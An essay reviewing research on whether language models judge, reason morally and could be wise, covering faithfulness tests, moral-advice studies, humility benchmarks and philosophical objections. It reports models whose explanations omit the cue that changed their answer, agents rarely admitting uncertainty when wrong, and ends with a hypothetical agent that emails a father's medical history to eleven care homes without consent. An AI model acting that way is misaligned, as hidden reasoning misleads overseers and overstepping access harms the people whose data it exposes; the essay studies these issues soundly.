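Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. They can test this by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. When a hint in the prompt had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

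Models can also add citations after producing an answer. Khurana and colleagues cite a finding that this was true of up to 57% of citations in systems that retrieve documents.

Models recall more facts and solve more problems when they write out their reasoning, so the written reasoning evidently helps to produce many of their answers. But it is an incomplete record of what influenced those answers, and it may omit the deciding influence.

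The missing connection is what philosophers call the basing relation, which links a belief to the reason for which someone actually holds it. Suppose two drivers read a notice that the bridge on Mill Road is shut, and both avoid the road. One avoids it because of the notice, and the other because his horoscope warned him against bridges. If a passenger asks, both can quote the notice, which is a good reason, but the second driver would have avoided the road without it.

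Chacón Sartori argues that models often lack this link between explanation and action. In one of his experiments, a model chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions. Much of what determines the program's speed is hidden in the hardware. The model's rate of successful choices was 31 percentage points higher than its rate of correct explanations. In another experiment, the model chose settings for training a neural network, where the effects are easier to observe, and its rate of correct explanations was 30 points higher than its rate of successful choices. Its explanations were equally coherent in both experiments.

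These experiments covered only two tasks, and the 61-point difference between them has a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. They also don't show directly that the model acted on something other than its stated reasons, because it is possible to rely on an explanation that is wrong. For centuries, for example, sailors navigated successfully by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turned around the Earth. A planted cue is better evidence, because the tester knows what changed the answer.

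### Seven stages and "Epistemia"

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think language models have a more basic problem than unfaithful explanations. They divide human judgement into seven stages and match each with a process in a language model. They call the gap at each stage a fault line.

| Human stage | Counterpart in a model | Fault line |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory and social information | Text prompt | Grounding |
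| Making sense of the situation | Splitting text into tokens | Parsing |
| Memory, intuitions and concepts | Statistical associations between words | Experience |
| Emotions, motives and goals | Calculation through the network's layers | Motivation |
| Reasoning about causes | Combining the text in the prompt | Causality |
| Monitoring one's own uncertainty | Forced confidence and invented answers | Metacognition |
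| Judgement guided by values | Predicting probable text | Value |

For example, a person who hears "Say that again and see what happens" can usually recognise a threat from the speaker's voice and face. A model given only a transcript has neither, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect it may treat the sentence as neutral. At the last stage, a person who judges badly may lose a friend or a job, while a model's mistakes have no consequences for it. This is close to Smith's requirement of having a stake in the world.

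Some of the fault lines are better supported than others. A chatbot clearly can't lose a job, as a person can. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that models lack metacognition entirely and that "I'm not sure" is only a form of words. This is hard to reconcile with evidence that models' hedged answers are wrong more often than their unhedged ones. The paper also claims that people can refrain from judging, whereas models "must predict". A model does have to produce a next token, but it can still decline to judge by writing "I don't know".

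They call the result *Epistemia*, the condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks cancerous gets a finished answer and feels informed, though neither the person nor, on this view, the model has examined any evidence. Epistemia differs from ordinary over-trust in machines because it doesn't depend on how often the machine is wrong. Even if the answer about the mole is correct, the person still hasn't evaluated the evidence for it.

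It isn't entirely clear whether Epistemia comes from people or from language models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues insist that it is not "a psychological quirk" and trace it to how the models work, but in Scientific American, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. The evidence for the psychological explanation is stronger. People tend to believe fluent and confident speakers, and jurors in one mock trial found the more confident witnesses more credible. The 50 people who rated news sites also gave weight to professional writing, which language models produce easily.

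### The objection that the comparison is uneven

In *Beyond Epistemia* (July 2026), Cabitza and Colombo replied that the warning is sound but the comparison behind it is wrongly framed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a bare model, without the search tools, databases, reviewers and rules that usually surround it, to a person with a body, a past, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes. Much of the contrast therefore comes from how the comparison was set up.

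Cabitza and Colombo also question whether the stages correspond at all. Splitting text into tokens is not a poor version of understanding a situation, just as moving a pen is not a poor version of interpreting the legal argument being written down. The human counterpart to tokenisation could equally be the retina's activity, which breaks a scene into signals from separate cells without recognising anything in it.

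Cabitza and Colombo also find the account of human reasoning too flattering. People mistake correlations for causes and defend opinions they formed for other reasons. Science is reliable largely because written records, replication and hostile reviewers make up for these failings. They conclude that we should assess the whole practice in which people request, interpret, check and use a generated text.

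They illustrate this with two clinicians who use the same model. One consults only the model. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, separates them from the model's summary and shows any conflicts between sources. This clinician must then verify and countersign each statement before it enters the patient's record. Unlike the first practice, the second lets someone trace a claim to its source and challenge it, and makes clear who is responsible for it.

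This unit is similar to the arrangement Reynolds describes, with more emphasis on responsibility. It suits Sellars and Brandom's account particularly well, because the clinician who countersigns a statement can be asked to defend it. But the second clinic may judge well because the clinician does the judging, so we could not tell from its success whether the model weighed the symptoms or matched a few words in the notes. Cabitza and Colombo accept much of this. They deny that the model understands or bears responsibility, and see its role as producing text for others to evaluate.

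The remaining disagreement is over what the added safeguards achieve. Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider search tools and similar additions "partial mitigations" that can make Epistemia worse, because sources make an answer more persuasive. Cabitza and Colombo think Quattrociocchi and colleagues reach this conclusion because they look for judgement only inside the model. A hospital could test the effect of sources by putting errors into some of the model's summaries and counting how many the clinicians catch with and without the guideline passages on screen. If they countersigned more of the errors with the passages on screen, the sources would be leading them to trust summaries they had not properly checked.

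## Can a model judge what ought to be done, or only report what people say ought to be done?

A hospital can count how many planted errors its clinicians catch, because a guideline defines what counts as an error. Moral advice has no such agreed guideline. If a chatbot advises someone to break a promise, it is hard to show that the advice is wrong, and sometimes hard to tell what kind of claim the chatbot is making.

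### One sentence, three claims

Suppose Nora has promised to help a friend move house. On the way, she meets a stranger who will miss his daughter's wedding unless somebody drives him there. She can't do both, and her friend isn't answering the phone. She asks a chatbot what to do, and it replies, "You should drive him to the wedding."

That sentence could be a prediction of what most people would say. It could state what a particular moral code implies, such as act utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Or it could be a verdict on what is right. Different things would show that it was mistaken in each case:

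| The reply taken as | What would show that it was mistaken |
|---|---|
| A prediction of opinion | A survey in which most people tell Nora to keep her promise |
| An implication of act utilitarianism | Evidence that helping the friend would do more good overall |
| A verdict on what is right | Stronger reasons for keeping the promise than for breaking it |

In a society where most people approve of slavery, "Slavery is acceptable" is a correct prediction of opinion and a terrible verdict.

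Speakers can indicate whether they are judging what ought to be done or reporting what others think, for instance by starting with "Most people would say", and chatbots often do. But the wording doesn't show how the answer was produced. An adviser who wants to be liked may guess the popular view and present it as her own judgement. Models are well equipped to do the same, since they have learned to predict what people write, including their moral opinions, and to give answers that raters prefer.

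New evidence should also affect the claims differently. If a survey finds that most people would keep the promise, that is enough to revise a prediction of opinion, but a verdict should change only if the survey gives some reason to think that Nora's adviser overlooked something.

### What would there be to track?

We can test whether an answer about a bridge tracks the truth by imagining the bridge shut and asking whether the answer would change. We can test a verdict about Nora in a similar way, by supposing that her friend had released her from the promise or that the stranger had invented the wedding. But someone then has to decide how the verdict ought to change, and no one can look that up. Moral principles are even harder to test. If promises matter morally, we can't easily describe a situation where they don't and everything else is the same. Sums raise a similar problem, but we can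 check them with a calculator.

What a model would have to track depends on what moral claims are about, which is the subject of metaethics. Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If this is true, there are moral facts to track, but no instrument detects them. A model could learn these facts only from people whose writing reflected them, or by reasoning from that writing, and it would also pick up those people's mistakes.

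Constructivists hold that moral truths are the results of some procedure of reasoning or agreement. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A model would track moral truth if its answers depended on what that procedure would produce. A correct prediction of what people would agree to under ideal conditions would then also be a correct moral verdict, though a correct prediction of what they say today might not be. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that constructivism would make moral truth easier for AI to find, because we can verify what people would care about in other circumstances. That seems optimistic, since nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions and people disagree about which conditions would be ideal.

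Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, such as approval, instead of describing facts. On the simplest version, saying "You should drive him" is more like cheering for an option than stating a fact. A model then has no moral facts to track, and the question becomes whether it has any attitudes to express. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, still call moral claims true. On their view, anyone who says that a model's verdicts track moral truth is partly endorsing how it responds to promises and people's needs, which is itself a moral judgement.

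People face the same difficulty, because evolution favoured ancestors who reproduced, whether or not their moral beliefs were true. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that if moral facts are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to them. Anyone who believes in such facts but dismisses models because their training didn't aim at moral truth therefore has to explain how people do any better. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if people have some philosophical knowledge even though evolution didn't select for it, a system trained more directly to reason well might have more.

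However, people may differ from models in a relevant way, because someone who has been in pain has a reason to think pain is bad that doesn't come from what others say. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a system without feelings might lack this insight, but replies that models pick up human intuitions from text and already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. Such agreement shows that models can reproduce the human view, but not that they have their own grounds for it.

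### What readers' ratings measure

Researchers can avoid metaethics by asking people which advice they prefer. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in a *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

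In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating the average opinion of online raters as more reliable than Appiah's. A reader who skims a dilemma may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Another team, including Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School, had students, ethics experts and 100 online evaluators compare Appiah's advice with that of the older GPT-4. The team found no significant difference in how they valued the two.

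Style can also affect the ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by undergraduates and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to the way it wrote. To reduce this problem, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before comparing its advice with his on 20 dilemmas.

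Better controls for style would make the ratings fairer, but the ratings would still measure readers' approval. A system that only predicted which advice readers would like could score as well as one that weighed Nora's promise against the stranger's need. So the results are good evidence that GPT-4o could write moral advice people respect, but weak evidence that its verdicts were right.

### Does the verdict survive a change of wording?

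Consistency is easier to test than correctness, because contradictory verdicts can't both be right. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in a series of studies. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did (a stronger omission bias). In problems where a group does better if its members cooperate, the models were more altruistic than people.

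A second study, with 474 people, found the omission bias again and also a bias towards the word "no". Researchers can distinguish the two by reversing the question. A model biased towards inaction answers "no" to "Should Nora stop for the stranger?" and "yes" to "Should Nora drive on?", which is the same advice both times. A model biased towards "no" gives that answer to both questions and contradicts itself. Most of the models had this second bias, but the people didn't.

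The researchers found both biases again in a study with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* suggests that such sensitivity to surface details may mean the models lack reliable moral reasoning. This sensitivity also counts against the view that models only report human opinion, since the people in these studies had no such preference for "no". In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

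Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options in a question from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, which relied on such questions, don't hold up.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a much larger test, with 1.35 million trials covering 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A model that answers "yes" too often could be responding to the word itself, its place in the list of options, or its role of agreeing with the question. Reversing the question alone doesn't show which, so Huang varied the question, the order of the options and their labels separately.

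The largest apparent biases towards "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models, by contrast, looked unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but they favoured one kind of verdict by up to 0.42 on Huang's scale, even when the labels changed. Reversing the question can miss two biases that cancel, such as a bias towards the word "no" and an equally strong bias towards agreeing. Asking the models to reason first changed the biases but didn't remove them.

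Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model record them. The stances measured this way agreed closely with those from a graded scale that avoided yes-or-no answers (a median correlation of 0.87). So the models seem to have fairly stable moral stances, which a forced "yes" or "no" can distort. But a stable stance isn't necessarily a judgement about what ought to be done, because a model that consistently predicted public opinion would produce the same result.

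### Marking the reasoning instead of the answer

Two people could give Nora opposite advice and both reason well. *MoReBench* (2025) therefore scores a model's reasoning rather than its choice. The test has 1,000 dilemmas, including whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. For each dilemma, people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria (23,018 across the test) and weighted them from −3 to +3. In Nora's case, a model might get +3 for considering whether the friend can manage without her and −3 for suggesting that she lie to the friend.

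The researchers marked the written reasoning of 14 models from 2025 on half of the dilemmas, using another language model as the marker. These are the shares of criteria that the reasoning satisfied:

| Type of criterion | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Reasons clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Explains how the considerations weigh against one another | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
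| Helps the person to act | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoids illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The models were best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at weighing considerations, the part closest to judgement. Scores on mathematics and programming tests did not predict how well a model would do. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they wrote out more of their steps, so a low score may mean that a model considered something without writing it down. For some commercial models, the researchers could mark only a summary of the reasoning. Even the high-quality arguments of about 500 words that experts wrote for 30 of the dilemmas scored only 0.53 out of 1.

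A second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases and scored 0.55, which was not significantly different from the first group's score. The marking scheme therefore doesn't seem to favour either side. But a high score can't show that a verdict is correct, since equally good reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion.

A separate set of 150 dilemmas tests whether models can work out what a given moral theory implies. The models satisfied 65.9% of the criteria for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% for act utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. A model can work out what a theory implies without endorsing it, just as a student can explain what Kant would say about Nora's promise and disagree with him.

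### Moral competence or a facsimile of it?

Textbooks and advice columns discuss promises and strangers in need at length, so a model may be able to discuss Nora's case convincingly by imitating them, without understanding the moral reasoning. Its answers to ordinary questions may not reveal whether it understands. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*.

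They identify two further difficulties. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, such as how long a drive takes. People in different places also have different moral outlooks, so a model used worldwide can't be marked against one country's opinions. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision for which plausible advice would not be enough. The researchers argue that evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave reliably across many cases, including untested ones.

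Haas and colleagues propose combining adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, which look for signs of competence. For Nora, an adversarial test might keep the familiar story of a promise and a stranger but mention in passing that the friend cancelled the move last night. A model imitating the usual discussion might still warn her about breaking her word. A confirmatory test might gradually make the stranger's need more serious, from a missed lunch to a medical emergency, and check that the advice changed sensibly. Researchers would still need moral judgement to decide what was sensible, though people rarely disagree about the two ends of the scale.

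Such tests require more than agreement with human verdicts. Existing tests mostly check for that agreement, and Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar worry in *Beyond Verdicts* that they may miss abilities a model needs in real use. A review by Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues also criticises researchers for relying too much on prepackaged scenarios. The writer of a tidy dilemma has already picked out the facts that matter, but Nora has to notice for herself that the stranger is about to miss a wedding.

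### Systems meant to do philosophy

Some philosophers think AI could go beyond reproducing familiar moral views. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers what this would take. Philosophers often extend a concept from familiar cases to strange ones. They compare their intuitions about particular cases with general principles and revise both until they fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. AI systems will need to extend concepts such as honesty and manipulation in a similar way. For example, a very capable system might know that Nora would choose the friend if it described the options one way and the stranger if it described them another. Asking her which description she preferred wouldn't solve the problem, because the wording of that question would influence her too.

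Carlsmith says a system needs both the capability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability eventually, but thinks the disposition will be harder to secure. Carlsmith's suggestions include training on good examples of people extending a concept in practice, having skilled philosophers evaluate the reasoning, and studying what happens to a system's views when it reflects on them.

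Carlsmith's standard in this essay is "human-like" rather than correct philosophy, because he thinks some ethical questions may have no objectively correct answer. Even then, we might care that AI extends our concepts the way we would. But people differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value, so this leaves open whose way AI should follow. Carlsmith compares this with the question of whose values an AI system should serve and doesn't try to settle either. He also doesn't require a system to get every philosophical question right, since people constantly make philosophical mistakes and most of them aren't disastrous.

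*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype by Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros that investigates sources, develops arguments and examines objections. It records the premises of each argument and a claim about how they support the conclusion, and later work can challenge either. It uses about two billion tokens a day. Pensatura might help answer, for example, how much authority an AI laboratory should give to a system that helped design its own tests. Clay wants philosophical judgement to be available quickly enough to inform such decisions.

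Pensatura can use the proof checker Lean to check some of its arguments, but Lean doesn't test their premises. It would accept the argument that Nora ought to drive the stranger because she ought to do whatever prevents more distress, and driving him would prevent more. It would also accept the argument that she ought to help her friend because she ought to keep any promise that nobody has released her from. A record like Pensatura's would at least show that the disagreement was about the premises.

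Clay asks other philosophers to help decide what would count as success. Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy site that published the post, doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers and worries about what such technology might replace. An *AI philosophy competition* may provide some evidence of quality. Its judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, are due to announce the results in January 2027. They can assess whether the essays are good philosophy, but probably not whether the conclusions are true.

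### Agreement after reflection

A realist would say that a system could always reach the conclusions people would endorse after careful reflection and still be wrong. Aristotle reflected on ethics more carefully than almost anyone of his time and defended slavery, and a system that extended his way of thinking might have defended it too. Carlsmith accepts that a consensus in ethics isn't necessarily right, and that ethical judgements never get the kind of feedback a forecaster gets when an event happens. A reader of the essay added that much of human philosophy must be mistaken, given how widely philosophers disagree.

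Aristotle might have changed his mind about slavery if he had reflected more and listened to slaves. But Bentham's Bulldog warns that reflection may only make someone's beliefs more coherent, so a person who starts from the wrong premises could end up consistently wrong. And if we say people haven't reflected enough whenever we reject their conclusions, we are relying on some other way of telling which conclusions are right.

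A constructivist can answer the objection more directly. If moral truth is whatever people would agree to under the right conditions, a system that reached that agreement couldn't be wrong, and the only remaining doubt is whether it had got the conditions right. An expressivist would say that calling the agreed view mistaken expresses disapproval of it, and someone could disapprove even if everyone else had reflected and agreed.

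Bentham's Bulldog hopes to find some evidence of moral truth in agreement between AI systems that reason in very different ways. But systems trained on much the same text could agree because they share the same mistakes. The researcher Carl Shulman proposes training systems to reason in different ways, finding out which do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then asking those systems about ethics. This should favour good reasoning, but it doesn't test the moral views a system starts from. A system could forecast perfectly and still start from the wrong view of whether keeping a promise matters more than helping a stranger in need. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this problem and estimates a roughly 60% chance that AI could, in principle, discover the right answers to important moral questions.

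## Could a model be called wise?

Someone could know the right answers to many moral questions and still handle a family quarrel badly. People usually call someone wise only after seeing them handle such situations well more than once. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what wisdom requires beyond good practical judgement and a sense of one's own limits, so a model might be wise on one account and not on another.

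### What wisdom requires

In Plato's *Apology*, an oracle declares that nobody is wiser than Socrates. This puzzles him, so he questions politicians, poets and craftsmen. The craftsmen know their crafts, but they assume this means they also understand the most important things in life. Socrates decides that he is wiser in one small respect, because he doesn't think he knows what he doesn't know.

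Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. By Socrates's standard, the chatbot should recognise that it doesn't know how he sleeps or how he copes with strangers. If it writes about him as confidently as it proves theorems, it makes the same mistake as the craftsmen Socrates questioned, who thought their skill in a trade made them wise about other matters.

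In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as the ability to work out what to do for a good life, and to act on it. He observed that young people can be good at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular situations, which people get to know through experience. He also distinguished it from cleverness, which is skill in reaching any goal, good or bad. A practically wise person also has good aims, and acquires them partly by repeatedly acting well.

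*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) compares several modern psychological theories of wisdom. The Berlin model defines wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. In Robert Sternberg's balance theory, wise people use their knowledge for the common good, balancing their own interests against those of others and society. In Igor Grossmann's model, people reason wisely when they recognise the limits of their knowledge, seek out other viewpoints, combine them and allow for change. Ruth would reason wisely in this sense if she asked what her father and brother wanted, and thought about next year as well as next week.

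Two of the theories Johnson and colleagues list also make reflection on life experience part of wisdom. Grossmann's theory does not, so it is the easiest for a model to satisfy.

### The proposal for wise machines

Grossmann co-wrote the paper, and its proposal builds on his approach. Johnson and colleagues published the final version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve. Ruth's problem is one of these because her father's safety and his freedom can't be measured on a common scale, she can't list everything that might happen, and a year of caring for him could change what she wants.

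People approach such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies. These include rules of thumb, such as "respect his wishes" or "avoid the worst outcome", and stories about how things might go. But these strategies can conflict. Respecting her father's wishes would keep him at home, while avoiding the worst outcome might mean moving him before he leaves the gas on.

Wise people therefore also need metacognitive strategies for monitoring and managing their own reasoning. They use these to find missing information, choose between strategies that conflict, and check that the result isn't absurd. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows more" are both sensible rules, and she is wise because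 she sees which one fits.

Johnson and colleagues think AI systems are especially weak at this. They suggest having a system check its confidence at certain points and seek outside verification when its confidence is too low, or adding a separate module that audits its reasoning. Training could first teach a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then how to show it. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't report any system built this way that turned out wiser.

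A system could also manage its own reasoning well while pursuing a bad aim. A burglar who knows which locks he can't pick, asks an accomplice about the alarm and plans for the dog has shown humility, sought another perspective and considered different scenarios. Aristotle would have called him clever rather than wise. Johnson and colleagues report that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that AI might too. But people often learn self-criticism and concern for others in the same upbringing, and a model might learn one without the other. A consensus model of wisdom that Grossmann and others published in 2020 excludes such cases by requiring moral grounding as well as sound metacognition.

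### Testing for humility

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested part of what Socrates and Grossmann require. It examined what agents do when the evidence contradicts an answer the underlying model already favours, or when two sources contradict each other. An agent that notices a conflict and can't resolve it should tell the user.

When the researchers supplied two passages with contradictory answers, all four agents with results were more than 30 percentage points less accurate than when the passages agreed. On questions that took several rounds of searching, some agents were good at noticing conflicts but poor at reporting them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the Claude Code software, scored 90% for recognising conflicts on one set of questions, yet it often expressed no doubt when it answered wrongly. Across the agents and question sets, the fitted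 share of wrong answers with an admission of uncertainty fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high.

The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, one of the sets of search questions, the share of wrong answers in which agents admitted uncertainty rose sharply:

| Model behind the agent | Usual prompt | With the added instruction |
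|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% |

So the models could express doubt when asked but rarely did so without being asked. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2% with the new instruction, and most other combinations of agent and question set showed a similar trade-off.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that attached "I could be mistaken" to every answer would score 100%. A blanket disclaimer doesn't show that the agent knows which things it doesn't know, as Socrates did. Sun and colleagues also didn't test whether the differences between the two prompts were statistically significant, and stronger models than the ones they used existed by October 2026.

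Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes a broader test, which follows a model's advice as the circumstances change. A good adviser should reconsider if Ruth reports that her father left the gas on last night, but not if she reports that her brother has repeated his opinion more loudly. A panel that includes experts and representatives of the people affected decides beforehand which changes matter and which responses are acceptable. A model gets credit for sticking to its advice only if the original advice was adequate.

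Piran hasn't yet validated the test. A preliminary study covered 71 evaluation records and used an earlier marking scheme. No one knows yet whether the scores would predict good decisions any better than ordinary measures of ability do.

### What Anthropic is aiming for

Some developers say they want models to have practical wisdom. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses in training, "We generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules itself, and to act well in cases the rules don't cover. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, identifies this kind of judgment with Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

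Anthropic still sees a place for rules where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Aristotle's wise person might agree, since good judgement includes knowing when not to trust one's own.

Anthropic's stated aim isn't evidence that it succeeded. According to The Decoder, the company uses the constitution to generate training examples, so the aim can influence the model. But training on descriptions of good judgement could also produce a model that describes good judgement well without exercising it, and the company's intentions don't show which happened. A Claude model didn't admit uncertainty in most of its wrong MoNaCo answers, which is a small piece of evidence that the aim is some way from being met.

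### No life to learn from

In two recent documents, the Catholic Church has objected that wisdom requires experience. In one of them, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), two Vatican departments argue that people can gain new wisdom from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device working only with data can match this. They hold that "true wisdom demands an encounter with reality". They add that people, unlike machines, can listen to conscience and judge prudently what good is possible in a situation.

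In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), Pope Leo XIV (2026) writes that AI systems have no experiences or bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't mature through relationships. In his view, people grow through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity, whereas what developers call learning is statistical adaptation, which can be very effective but involves no inner growth.

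Leo XIV also acknowledges that even the designers of AI systems have a limited understanding of how they work, and that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. His conclusion therefore rests less on what researchers have found inside models than on a view of the human person as a unity of body and soul whose intelligence develops over a whole life. Readers who don't share that view can still accept the more modest point that chatbots haven't lived through experiences such as caring for a parent.

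The best reply is that much human wisdom is second-hand. Johnson and colleagues describe folk wisdom as largely rules of thumb that one generation passes to the next. Catholic priests, for example, advise couples about marriage, though most have never married. A model has trained on accounts by far more carers than Ruth could ever meet.

But a priest has usually loved people and lost some of them, which helps him tell an honest account from a sentimental one. Carers also leave things out of what they write because they are ashamed of them or think them too obvious to mention. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that a model has Aristotle's kind of wisdom. It is weaker against the claim that a model only reasons as Grossmann describes, since a person can recognise ignorance and ask for another point of view without having been through the same trouble.

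### No memory and nothing to lose

If Ruth moves her father and he stops eating, the model that advised her will probably never get that information, and it will give the next person the same advice. A human adviser might hear what happened and reconsider the advice.

Models lack continuity because of how people currently use them, and this could change. Developers can add a memory of earlier conversations, ask users how things turned out and use the answers in later training. Being wise also doesn't require new memories. Someone who can no longer form them after an injury may still give excellent advice based on their earlier life. That person has a past in which their own decisions had consequences they had to live with, which a model mostly lacks. Reinforcement learning gives a model something like this for programs and proofs, but there is no automatic check for a family's decision about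 a care home, and its results may take years to appear.

A model also has nothing at risk, which on Smith's account rules out judgement altogether. Yet an adviser can be better for having no stake. Courts expect judges to step aside from cases in which they have an interest. Grossmann and Ethan Kross found in 2014 that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship troubles than about their own. But a good friend with nothing to lose still cares what happens to you, so these examples don't fully answer the objection. If a model lacks something essential, it is more likely to be that concern than personal risk. Observers disagree about whether a model could care, but a lack of concern might show in practice, for instance if a model told Ruth what she wanted to hear when her father's welfare depended on her hearing something else.

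### Wise advice from an adviser that isn't wise

The wisest advice Ruth gets could be "Don't decide this week. Get someone to cover three nights, sleep, and then see how it looks." It would be just as wise from a chatbot as from her grandmother. Leo XIV acknowledges that artificial imitations of advice and empathy can be "genuinely helpful", but warns that they may mislead some users into thinking they have a relationship with a person.

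Readers may come to a similar view. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that people's preference for a human answer shrank considerably once they saw the AI's full answer. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, still thinks people want to hear from somebody "who has suffered, who has loved". They may want this because they wish for company, more than because they doubt the advice.

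*What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026), a commentary in Catholic Insight rather than Church teaching, explains why someone might resist calling the adviser itself wise. If a machine copied the baseball player Pete Rose's signature molecule by molecule, the copy would still be a fake, like Frankfurt's counterfeit.

For some things, history doesn't matter. A copied key opens the door as well as the original. Advice seems similar, since what matters to Ruth is whether it fits her situation. It is harder to say whether a person's wisdom depends on her history, but imagine a perfect duplicate of Ruth's grandmother, made this morning. The duplicate would have no past, yet it would presumably notice, advise and act just as she does, and it would be odd to deny that it was wise. If the duplicate is wise, the grandmother's experience matters because of what it left in her. A model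 could then be wise without having lived a life, provided its training had left something comparable.

One good reply wouldn't show that a model is wise. A fortune cookie might contain good advice, such as "Never decide when you are tired", but the message would be the same for someone whose house was on fire. A wise adviser has to give advice that fits a wide range of cases and hold back when they don't know enough.

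### Wise words and wise conduct

Aristotle noticed that drunk people can recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a science they don't yet know. He compared people who discuss virtue but don't practise it to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then ignore the instructions.

This difference is easier to see in an agent, which acts, than in a chatbot that only answers questions. Suppose Ruth gives an agent access to her email and asks it to collect prices from care homes. The homes won't quote without a medical history, and her father's is in her inbox. To finish the task, the agent sends the file to eleven homes, though the same model might have told Ruth to get her father's consent first if she had asked its opinion.

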